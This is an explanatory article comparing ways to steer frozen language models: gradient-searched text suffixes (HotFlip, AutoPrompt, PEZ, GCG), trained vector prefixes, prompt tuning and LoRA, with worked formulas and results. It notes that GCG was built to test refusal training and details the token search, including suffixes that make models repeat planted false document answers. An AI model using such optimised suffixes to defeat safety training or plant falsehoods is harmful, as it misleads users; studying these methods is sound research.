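# Steering a frozen language model with gradient-derived suffixes, compared with fine-tuning and prompting

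## Frozen models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) set by training. Someone who wants different behaviour, such as answers in German or answers that stick to a supplied document, usually either writes an instruction or trains the weights further. A third family of methods leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradients, which training also uses, to work out what to add to the input or how to adjust the numbers the model computes from it. The addition can be a short string of text, often gibberish to a human reader, or a few trained vectors. A model whose weights stay fixed while someone steers it is called a *frozen model*.

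Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from downloadable open-weight models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters.

### From text to probabilities

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one token, either by sampling from these probabilities or by taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a long answer.

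Each token starts as an embedding, a vector learned during training for that vocabulary item. The vector passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, transformer chapter), and each layer adds to it. The vectors at every layer and token position are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score per vocabulary item. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

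Positions exchange information through attention. From the vector at each position, the model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to and including $i$, and uses the results to weight an average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

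Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the weights at "it" are high for "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun might refer to. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

The condition $j \le i$ is the *causal mask*. The program applies it by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, training would be pointless because the model could see the next word, which makes predicting it easy (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025).

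The mask also means that keys and values don't change when more text arrives, so the program keeps them in a *key-value cache*. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) divides a model's work into a prefilling phase, which computes the keys and values of the whole input in one pass, and a decoding phase, which adds one new pair (per layer and head) for each generated token. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) puts the cache for Llama 2 7B at about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens, or half a megabyte per token. While the model generates its answer, attention reaches the earlier text only through the cache, so editing the stored numbers can change the answer without changing the prompt.

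### The loss of a target answer

To steer a model towards a particular answer, an optimiser needs a number for how far off the model currently is. The usual choice is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the wanted answer, averaged over those tokens. For an input $x$ and a target answer $t$ of $m$ tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})$$

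Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) minimise this formula in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* to search for text that makes a model follow a document. The term $t_{<j}$ stands for the earlier target tokens, which the calculation takes as already written.

Suppose a user types "Good morning" and we want the model to reply "Guten Morgen.", which we can treat as three tokens. In this invented but realistic example, the model gives "Guten" a probability of 0.02, "Morgen" 0.60 once "Guten" is in place, and the full stop 0.90. The negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 0.51 and 0.11, so the loss is their mean, 1.51. Most of the loss comes from the first token, because a reply that has begun in German tends to continue in German. If an addition to the input raises the probability of "Guten" to 0.50 and changes nothing else, the first term drops to 0.69 and the loss to 0.44, while the probability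 of the complete reply rises from about 1% to 27%.

The gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the computation. The derivative of the loss term for "Guten" with respect to that token's raw score is $p - 1$, or $-0.98$ at the start, so raising the score by 0.1 cuts the term by roughly 0.098. Backpropagation carries this derivative back through the layers to the activations, the embeddings and the weights. Training uses the derivatives for the weights to update them. Steering a frozen model discards the weight derivatives and uses those for another part of the computation.

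Tokens are discrete, so they can't be moved a little way along a gradient as a vector can. For example, there is no token 3% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Methods that produce real text therefore have to search over possible tokens.

### What an optimiser can change

In *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat control as maximising a score on the model's output. They write that one could raise this score by varying the output itself, the weights, or the model's internal representation of the input.

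Varying the output means searching over answers. The simplest method generates twenty replies, scores them and keeps the best, all without access to the model's gradients or weights. It fails if the model never produces a good reply. Guided searches over token sequences are another option, but Cai and colleagues reject them as complex and inefficient.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as a change from the original weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, chosen to maximise the log-probability of the target answers across a training set. This objective is the loss above with its sign reversed, summed over many examples. The change $\Delta\Phi$ has as many parameters as the model.

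Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices. A weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is tiny. Take a square matrix at GPT-3's width of 12,288, with $r = 4$. The full matrix has about 151 million entries; $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304. Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before. Once training ends, the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the result at the original speed. *BaLoRA* (2026) still gives essentially the same definition.

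LoRA is a form of fine-tuning, because adding the product of $A$ and $B$ to the original weights has exactly the same effect as changing the weight matrix. LoRA papers describe the original weights as "frozen" because training updates only $A$ and $B$, but a model with LoRA is not frozen in the sense used above.

The input representation is where *prompting* belongs. A person writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and places it in the model's input. As Jurafsky and Martin note, this leaves the weights alone and changes only the context and the activations. Everything else in this family replaces the person's choice of words with a calculation:

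- An *optimised suffix* is a string of real tokens added after a prompt or passage. A discrete token search finds it, using gradients to shortlist replacements and then running the model to test them.
- A *soft prefix* or *soft suffix* consists of trained vectors that occupy token positions without having to match any token. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, train such vectors at every layer.
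- An activation edit changes the vectors that the model computes from text already present. One kind adds a *steering vector*, a direction that strengthens or weakens some behaviour.

Steering vectors can be computed without gradients. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", then subtract one run's activations from the other's at a chosen layer. They multiply the difference by a coefficient, typically of magnitude 3 to 15, and add it to the activations of a new prompt. The steered model continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" with text about a wedding. Other researchers find the direction by gradient descent.

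### Two meanings of "suffix"

The word causes real confusion, because two quite different methods use it.

Dinh Ho and colleagues search for a suffix, which is a piece of text added to the end of a passage. One of their test passages claims that the BBC develops macOS, but the model answers "Apple" instead. They add 20 tokens to the end of the passage, starting with the letter x repeated twenty times, and replace tokens to lower the loss of the answer "BBC". The user's question comes after those tokens, so the suffix is at the end of the passage but in the middle of the whole input.

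Cai and colleagues use a fixed question as the suffix, such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?", and place it after the model's own answer. They do not optimise its wording. The model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are used to compute a score, and the gradient of that score with respect to the cached keys and values of the original input (the *suffix gradient*) shows how to adjust them. The model then answers again from the adjusted cache. *Evaluation suffix* is a clearer name for this kind of question.

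An optimised suffix comes before the answer and affects it through attention, like any other text in the prompt. An evaluation suffix comes after the answer, and the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to it. It influences the next attempt only through gradients, which flow backwards through the computation.

### Three meanings of "inference-time"

Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it, and papers apply the label "inference-time" to methods with very different demands.

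The method of Cai and colleagues runs the optimisation at inference. For each new input, the program generates several answers, picks the one with the highest score, computes a gradient, updates the cache and repeats. Whoever runs it must be able to compute gradients and overwrite the cache while the user waits.

Dinh Ho and colleagues do all the optimising in advance. They need full access to the model's weights and gradients to search for a suffix, but after that anyone who can paste a document into a chat window can use the suffix.

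Activation steering at every generation step requires the operator to modify the model's activations each time it produces a token. The direction can be computed beforehand, and applying it takes one addition, but the method is available only to someone with access to the activations, such as a company that hosts the model, and not to a customer who only sends and receives text. Turner and colleagues intervene less often, adding the vector at chosen positions in the prompt. They contrast this with an earlier technique that repeats its edit at every next-token prediction.

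Trained vectors don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. They are optimised beforehand, like text suffixes, but can't be entered through an ordinary text interface.

| Method | When optimisation runs | Access it needs | Access needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Never | None | Text input |
| Optimised suffix (Dinh Ho and colleagues) | Beforehand | Weights and gradients | Text input |
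| Soft prefix (Li and Liang) | Beforehand | Weights and gradients | Insertion of vectors |
| Suffix gradient (Cai and colleagues) | Afresh for each input | Gradients and cache | The same, for each input |
| Steering vector at every step | Beforehand, or never | Activations, sometimes gradients | Activations, at every token |
| Fine-tuning | Beforehand | Weights and gradients | Text input to the changed model |

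### Prefixes reach further than suffixes

In a model with a causal mask, the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. Adding a suffix after a document therefore leaves the activations on the document unchanged, while adding a prefix can change them at every position.

The attention formula shows how. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) writes out the effect of a prefix as extra terms in the weighted average, and the result rearranges into something simple. If the added tokens take a share $\lambda_i$ of the attention at position $i$, then in the first layer, ignoring the shift in token positions, the output becomes

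$$o_i' = (1-\lambda_i)\, o_i + \lambda_i\, o_i^{\text{added}}$$

where $o_i^{\text{added}}$ is the weighted average over the added tokens alone. The addition dilutes what was there and mixes in its own values. This holds for any position to the right of the added text. With a prefix, that includes the document, so from the second layer up the document's own keys and values change too, and the differences build on each other. With a suffix, only the question and the answer feel the effect.

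A suffix can't change how the model encoded a document, but it can still affect how the model uses it. It can change the queries at later positions, and so which parts of the document the answer draws on.

Li and Liang tested whether the position of the trained vectors matters. They used a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 to turn tables of restaurant facts into sentences, placing the vectors either before the table (a prefix) or between the table and the output (an infix). An infix, like a suffix placed after the input, can affect the activations of the output but not those of the table. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written references, the prefix scored 69.7, while infixes of 1, 10 and 20 vectors scored 67.9, 67.2 and 66.7. Li and Liang believe the prefix did better because it can affect the activations of both the table and the output. That's plausible, but they did not isolate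 the cause, and the result comes from one dataset and one small, old model. The gap was also modest, so on this task most of the benefit was available without changing the model's encoding of the table.

The mask also makes suffixes faster to test than prefixes. A program can compute a document's cache once and reuse it for hundreds of candidate suffixes, but it must process the document again for every new prefix. The suffix gradient is not subject to the mask's restriction, because it directly changes the input's stored keys and values, including those at positions that appended text cannot alter.

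## Searching for a text suffix with gradients

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (about the size of Llama 3.1's), there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token suffixes, too many to test. Gradient descent also can't change the tokens in small steps, because the vectors between token embeddings don't correspond to any token.

One workaround is to let the vectors move freely and round each one to the nearest real token at the end. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, shows that this can fail completely. Twenty freely optimised vectors made two models of about 2 billion parameters answer English prompts in German more than 90% of the time. When Akar replaced optimised vectors with their nearest real tokens, the resulting text produced no German answers. Rounding can move a vector a long way, and a low loss at the original point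 is a poor guide to the loss at the new one.

*Discrete token search* avoids the problem by only ever running the model on real tokens.

### One step of the search

Suppose the goal is again the reply "Guten Morgen." to the prompt "Good morning". The program fills the suffix with something arbitrary, such as the letter x twenty times, and then repeats this step:

1. Run the model on the prompt, the current suffix and the target reply, and compute the target's loss $\mathcal{L}$.
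2. Backpropagate the loss to the suffix, which gives a gradient vector $g_i$ for the embedding at each position $i$.
3. Estimate what every possible swap would do to the loss.
4. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated drop.
5. Build $B$ candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change: a random position gets a random token from its shortlist.
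6. Run the model on all $B$ candidates, compute their real losses, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

The estimate treats the loss as a straight line. If position $i$ holds token $a$, with embedding $e_a$, then replacing it with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta_i(b) \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

Since $e_a$ is the same for every candidate, only $e_b \cdot g_i$ affects the ranking. One matrix multiplication computes this dot product for all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the estimates take very little compute.

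Dinh Ho and colleagues set $k = 256$ and $B = 512$ for their searches on single passages, with a suffix of 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 allows 2.56 million single swaps at each step. The shortlists cut these to 5,120, and the program runs the model on 512 of them. The final comparison covers only the new candidates, so the loss can go up if they are all worse than the current suffix.

The search changes one token at a time because each estimate assumes that the rest of the suffix stays fixed. *BayesPO* (2026), which searches for prompts by random sampling, reports that proposals that change many tokens at once often have very low acceptance rates, because the combined change can make the prompt much worse.

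### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose there is one open position, which currently holds "x", and the loss on "Guten Morgen." is 1.50. To keep the arithmetic short, let embeddings have two dimensions, and let the gradient at this position be $(-1.0, -0.4)$.

| Candidate | $e_b - e_x$ | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin" | (0.9, 0.5) | −1.10 | 0.40 | 1.62 |
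| "deutsch" | (0.6, 0.3) | −0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| "bitte" | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.34 | 1.16 | 1.05 |

"Berlin" has by far the best estimate, but it gives a higher loss than leaving the "x" in place. A program that relied on the estimates alone would choose it. With a shortlist of two, the program runs the model on "Berlin" and "deutsch", measures losses of 1.62 and 0.58, and keeps "deutsch". It doesn't test "bitte". That does no harm here, but the program would have missed "bitte" even if it had been the best of the three.

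The gradient is the slope of the loss at "x", and the estimate extends that slope in a straight line to the candidate. "Berlin" is 1.03 away from "x" and "bitte" only 0.32, so the real loss has much more room to curve before it reaches "Berlin". The estimated change also grows with distance, so the tokens with the largest estimated drops in loss are often the ones whose estimates are least reliable. The search therefore keeps a shortlist of 256 tokens instead of one.

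### From HotFlip to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The linear estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which studied how easily small edits change a text classifier's output. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" changed the classifier's label for a news story about Soweto's centenary from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Testing every letter at every position would take one run of the classifier per swap. *HotFlip* ranked all the swaps with one forward pass and one backward pass. For edits of several letters, it used a beam search that kept ten partial solutions and computed a fresh gradient after each change. It scored swaps by the estimate alone, without running the classifier to check each one.

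*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the gradient search to write prompts, and added a step that tested the shortlisted tokens by running the model. It used BERT and RoBERTa, which have 110 and 355 million parameters and fill in a blank instead of continuing a text. To classify film reviews, it placed the same few "trigger" tokens between every review and the blank, then adjusted them so that suitable words became likely in the blank, such as "marvelous" for a good review. At each step, it shortlisted replacements for one trigger using gradients from one batch of reviews, then tested them on a second batch.

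The best trigger for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, against 85.2% for the hand-written "this movie was" and 96.7% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The hand-written prompt was a weak baseline, though, because it was a single attempt with one answer word per class ("fantastic" and "terrible"), whereas the automatic method could use up to five. In a separate test, going from one answer word to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 points, so the extra answer words may explain most of the six-point gap. The evidence that triggers help is stronger for BERT, where the gap was 19 points and the extra words added only about 5.

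A test on factual recall avoids this problem, because each question has one correct word. BERT's top-ranked word was correct 43.3% of the time with the searched prompts and 31.1% with hand-written ones. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and every correct answer in the training data from the triggers, so that the search could not put common answers in the prompt. They also acknowledge that the greedy search is sometimes brittle, and that on unbalanced data the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

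Running the model on every shortlisted token gets expensive. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, dropped that stage altogether with a method called PEZ. It stores a list of free vectors $P$ and repeats two operations:

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'} \mathcal{L}(P')$$

$\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The program computes the gradient at the real tokens $P'$ but applies it to the free vectors $P$. Earlier methods overwrote the vectors with real tokens after every step, and they could get stuck because rounding undid any step too small to change the nearest token. PEZ keeps the unrounded vectors, so small steps add up until the nearest token changes. Wen and colleagues took the idea from training neural networks with binary weights, where the optimiser keeps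 an unrounded copy of each weight for the same reason.

Most of the PEZ experiments search for prompts for image generators. On film reviews, with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, PEZ reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for a modified version of AutoPrompt, 80.8% for an empty template and 93.4% for trained vectors. The modified AutoPrompt skipped the real evaluation of candidates to save time, so the result doesn't show that PEZ can match a full discrete search.

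Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues built Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, to test how well models' refusal training holds up. It uses the step described above, and is called "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time and "greedy" because it keeps the best candidate. AutoPrompt tests replacements for one position per step, while GCG compares candidates drawn from all positions. Other researchers have since used this kind of search for quite different purposes. *PromptCOS* (2025), for example, applies it to copyright auditing of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's text.

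### Choosing what to optimise

The search can use any loss for which the program can compute a gradient. The usual choice is the probability of a target string, and the details of the string matter a lot.

To make a model answer "BBC", Dinh Ho and colleagues use a target string made up of "BBC", a full stop, and the special token that ends the model's turn. The end-of-turn token is necessary for Gemma but makes no difference for Llama and Mistral. They also tried a target that ended in "because" instead of the full stop. On the same 60 items, the flip rate (the share on which the model switches to the document's answer) was 1.000 with the standard target and 0.750 with "because". With "because", the model would give the wanted answer and then explain why it was wrong, and the median response length rose from one word to 88. A target string can only make certain words more likely, so they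 also tried penalising the model's original answer, which lowered the flip rate from 0.996 to 0.818.

Even a very low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will give the target answer. One passage gives the main character of *Their Eyes Were Watching God* as Zora Neale Hurston, who actually wrote the novel. The search reduced the loss for her name to 0.008, but Llama still replied that the main character is Janie Crawford. At that loss, every token of the target has a probability above 90%, so a model that always picks the most likely token should have begun with "Zora", but Llama began with "The main character". Dinh Ho and colleagues point out that the target constrains only the first tokens of a reply, but this can't explain a reply that differs from the target at the very first token. The input in the test probably differed from the input that the search had scored. This could happen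 because the search works on token numbers, while the finished suffix is text, which a tokenizer may split differently when it reads it back in.

A right answer also lowers the loss regardless of how the model produces it. Shin and colleagues searched for prompts that would make BERT extract a fact from a sentence, and it got 90.7% right. They then replaced the facts with false ones and searched again. Accuracy fell to 56.4%, which means that much of the original score came from facts BERT had learned in pretraining.

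A string is an awkward target for a general behavior like answering in German, because most good German answers don't share an opening. Akar used "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:") as the target and ran a separate search for each of 30 prompts. Gemma 2 2B answered 11 of them in German and Qwen3 1.7B answered 25. When the same search used a loss that matches the activations a steering vector would produce, the counts rose to 26 and 29. Akar tried only one string and acknowledges that others might have done better.

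### One suffix for many prompts

A suffix that fits one prompt may be useless on the next. To find a *universal suffix* $s$, the program minimises the average of its losses $\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_N$ on a set of $N$ training prompts:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(s) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_1(s) + \mathcal{L}_2(s) + \dots + \mathcal{L}_N(s)}{N}$$

The search adds up the gradients from all the prompts to make the shortlists, then tests each candidate swap on every prompt. It won't choose a swap that helps one prompt a little but hurts two others a lot.

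The search can use the full set of passages from the start or add them gradually. Dinh Ho and colleagues first tried starting with one passage and adding another whenever the suffix solved all the current ones. They counted a passage as solved if the model's top prediction was the first token of the planted answer. This check wrongly failed models that gave the planted answer in a full sentence starting with another word, which delayed adding the next passage. Of the 120 passages, the search reached 49 on Llama, 14 on Mistral and 3 on Gemma.

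Using 20 passages from the first step raised the flip rate on unseen passages from 0.800 to 0.908 on Gemma and from 0.819 to 0.859 on Mistral, but lowered it from 0.977 to 0.969 on Llama. Each figure comes from a single run, so only the Gemma difference looks big enough to take seriously. Increasing the number of training passages from 20 to 90 on Llama raised the rate to 0.985, or two more flipped passages out of 131.

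Akar trained universal suffixes on 20 prompts to produce German answers, using the activation target. Llama 3.2 3B did as well on 30 new prompts (97%) as on the training prompts (95%). Gemma 2 2B dropped from 90% on the training prompts to 73% on the new ones, and Qwen3 1.7B dropped from 95% to 80%.

Training loss is a poor way to choose between finished suffixes. In the all-at-once runs of Dinh Ho and colleagues, the final loss was 0.012 on Llama and 1.643 on Gemma, yet Gemma's suffix still worked on nine in ten unseen passages. Two Mistral runs with different targets ended at losses of 0.016 and 0.126, and the run with the lower loss had the lower flip rate (0.791 against 0.823) because its suffix ended in a fragment that leaked into the answers. Reading the model's answers to held-out prompts is a better way to choose a universal suffix.

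### Length, starting text and random seed

Beyond some point, making the suffix longer seems to help little. Shin and colleagues got 42.9% on factual recall with five trigger tokens and 43.3% with seven. Akar tried 5 to 50 tokens on Gemma 2 2B, with five random seeds for each length, and found little to gain beyond 20. Extra length can also hurt. When Wen and colleagues lengthened their image prompts, the training loss kept falling, but prompts of more than 16 tokens gave worse images, which they attributed to overfitting. Dinh Ho and colleagues used 20 tokens, following the original GCG work, and did not tune the length.

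The starting text makes surprisingly little difference too. One would think that "Please answer in German" is a much better place to start than a row of x's. Akar compared the two on four models, again with the activation target:

| Model | German answers, starting from x's | Starting from "Please answer in German" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96.7% | 90.0% |
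| Qwen3 4B | 96.7% | 93.3% |

With 30 prompts per model, the largest difference is two answers. The loss has no term for readability, so the search can break up the instruction whenever a swap lowers the loss. Three of the four models were also already above 95% when the search started from the x's, so the instruction could add very little.

Since the program draws its candidates at random, two runs of the same search give different suffixes. How much this affects the results depends on the task. For the single-passage searches of Dinh Ho and colleagues, flip rates varied between seeds by ±0.004 on Llama, ±0.006 on Mistral and ±0.020 on Gemma, although they used only four seeds on Llama and two on the others. The German results vary much more between seeds. Akar ran a search on Gemma with a weaker activation target, then repeated it at higher numerical precision, and the success rate went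 from 53% to 70%, which is still within that variation. One remedy is to run the search several times and keep the best result. Wen and colleagues did this with five starting points and raised their image-similarity score on one dataset from 0.697 to 0.705.

### Counting the model runs

Testing candidates takes nearly all the compute in a search. The totals below follow from the published settings. One evaluation is one run of the model on one candidate suffix with one prompt.

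| Search | Steps | Candidates per step | Prompts | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinh Ho and colleagues, one passage | 100 | 512 | 1 | 51,200 |
| Akar, one prompt | 250 | 512 | 1 | 128,000 |
| Dinh Ho and colleagues, universal | 500 | 256 | 20 | 2,560,000 |
| Akar, universal | 250 | 512 | 20 | 2,560,000 |

So changing the answer to one question about one passage takes 51,200 evaluations and only 100 backward passes. The 248 Llama items in Dinh Ho and colleagues' main experiment take about 12.7 million evaluations in total.

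Evaluating a candidate takes much less compute than generating an answer, because the model processes the short target in one pass and a GPU can handle many candidates together. The total compute is still large for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But without the gradient, testing every possible single swap would take 2.56 million evaluations for one step on one prompt, about the same number as 50 complete single-passage searches.

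A universal search on 20 passages also takes as much compute as 50 single-passage searches. With more than 50 passages to treat, it takes less compute than searching for each one separately, but the user has to accept a few more failures.

Some of these runs were probably longer than necessary. In the universal German search, Akar saw little change in the loss after about 100 of the 250 steps. Stopping there would have saved 60% of the evaluations, assuming the German rate had also levelled off.

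### Cheaper and more readable searches

PEZ reduces the computation per step the most, because it calculates only one gradient and tests no candidates. Wen and colleagues used 3,000 steps for an image prompt. More recent work tries to combine this kind of continuous optimisation with greedy search. *LatentPrompt* (2025) describes one such method, by Wang and colleagues (2025), which also reuses gradients from earlier steps and aims to reduce the instability that rounding causes. The method improved results on several older models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2.

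For readability, the standard approach is to add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

The fluency term penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability. Wen and colleagues gave the term a small weight ($\lambda = 0.003$), so it is unsurprising that accuracy on film reviews barely fell, from 88.12% without the term to 88.05% with it.

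*BayesPO* builds the same trade-off into a probability distribution over prompts, which favors prompts that do the task and that a language model assigns high probability as text. The program samples from this distribution rather than always taking the best candidate. It uses gradients to propose new tokens, then accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that sometimes accepts a worse prompt. It runs several such chains at different "temperatures" so that those that explore more widely can help the others out of dead ends, which a greedy search has no comparable way to escape. The evidence so far comes from two small text-transformation tasks, on which the sampler found prompts that fit the task.

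Akar tried a simpler method. Halfway through a universal search, a larger model rewrites the gibberish suffix as fluent text of the same length, and the search continues from there. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, success on new prompts rose from 73% to 97% for Gemma 2 2B, and to 83% for Llama 3.1 8B. Rewriting made the loss jump, and it ended no lower than in the ordinary search, so the gain must come from something the loss doesn't capture, perhaps a request for German in the rewritten suffix.

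The finished suffix may still not be readable, because the search keeps replacing tokens for another 125 steps after the rewrite. Getting fluent text requires doing the rewrite last. On Gemma, this order scored 70% with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and zero with Llama 3.1 8B.

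## Trained vector prefixes and how near they come to fine-tuning

Vectors that don't have to match any token can be trained by ordinary gradient descent, with one gradient per step and no candidates to test. The two main methods differ in which layers of the model get trained vectors.

### Vectors at one layer or at every layer

*Prompt tuning* trains vectors at the input layer only. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed up to 150 vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's text and let the frozen model process the whole sequence as usual. If $P$ is the matrix of trained vectors, $E(x)$ the embeddings of the input $x$, and $\Phi_0$ the model's original weights, the objective is

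$$\max_{P} \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_{\Phi_0}(y \mid [P; E(x)])$$

where the sum runs over training examples with inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$. Fine-tuning maximises the same quantity, but by changing $\Phi$.

*Prefix-tuning* also adds positions before the input, but it trains a key $K$ and a value $V$ for each of them in every one of the model's $L$ layers:

$$\max_{K^{(1)},V^{(1)},\dots,K^{(L)},V^{(L)}} \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_{\Phi_0}(y \mid K^{(1)},V^{(1)},\dots,K^{(L)},V^{(L)}, x)$$

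Prefix-tuning in effect trains entries in the key-value cache directly, so they can take any value. In prompt tuning, the model computes its cache entries from trained input vectors, which limits them to what its weights can produce.

That freedom makes the prefix hard to train. Li and Liang found that optimising it directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix together with a network that expands it into the prefix, then discarded the network after training. When examples were scarce, starting from the activations of real words worked much better than starting from random numbers, even when the words were unrelated to the task, such as "elephant".

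Prefixes and suffixes can be trained on targets other than correct answers. Akar trained soft suffixes to match the activations that a steering vector produces, and Cai and colleagues trained a prefix on the results of their suffix gradients.

### A parameter count for Llama 3 8B

*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compares seven parameter-efficient adaptation methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and its settings serve as a worked example here. The model has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. Its keys and values have only 1,024 numbers each, because groups of attention heads share them.

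| Method | Calculation | Trained numbers | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | 100 × 4,096 | 409,600 | 0.005% |
| Prefix-tuning, 32 positions | 32 positions × 32 layers × 2 × 1,024 | 2,097,152 | 0.026% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 32 layers × 458,752 | 14,680,064 | 0.18% |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | About 8.03 billion | 100% |

The LoRA figure covers three matrices per layer. The key and value matrices each need 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920 numbers. The third, in the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), needs 16 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 294,912.

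These counts cover only the parameters left after training, and training can involve more. Belanec and colleagues expand their prefix through a small network with 512 hidden units during training. Its output layer produces 65,536 numbers per position, which takes about 33.6 million weights, more than twice as many as the LoRA update has.

### What the 2021 experiments found

Li and Liang compared prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning on three datasets where the task is to describe a table in writing. Their prefixes for the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 had 250,000 to 500,000 trained parameters. The scores below are BLEU scores, where higher is better.

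| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| E2E (restaurants) | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| WebNLG, topics seen in training | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| WebNLG, new topics | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| DART (open domain) | 46.2 | 46.4 |

The prefix's 18-point lead over fine-tuning on new topics shrinks to 4.6 points on the larger GPT-2, where the prefix scored 47.7 and fine-tuning 43.1. Something probably went wrong with the fine-tuning of the smaller model. Prefixes also led by an average of 2.9 BLEU with 50 to 500 training examples, and that lead shrank as the dataset grew.

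Fine-tuning did better than prefixes on a harder task, summarising BBC news articles in one sentence. Li and Liang used BART, a model that processes the whole input before generating text. Full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. The summarisation dataset has four times as many examples as the table datasets on average, and its inputs are 17 times longer.

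They also tried vectors at the input layer alone, which amounts to prompt tuning. On the restaurant data, ten such vectors scored 62.2 and twenty scored 61.9, compared with 69.7 for the full prefix. They argue that this result is an upper bound for any searched text prompt, because every real token is also a point in the input space. That's right in principle, but it assumes that gradient descent found the best vectors available.

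Lester and colleagues showed that the weakness of input-layer vectors depends on model size. They tested T5, a Google model that comes in five sizes up to 11 billion parameters, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Small models did clearly worse with prompt tuning than with fine-tuning, but the gap narrowed with each increase in size. At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning, including a stronger version that trained one model on all eight tasks together. At that size, even a single trained vector of 4,096 numbers gave strong results.

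T5 learned by filling in gaps in text, and prompts could not easily override the effects of this training. On many tasks, some of the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer and scored zero. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 as an ordinary language model for another 100,000 steps, 10% of the original number, before freezing it. The largest model needed this extra training much less than the others. Most SuperGLUE tasks require only a short label, so matching fine-tuning on them doesn't imply matching it on long pieces of writing.

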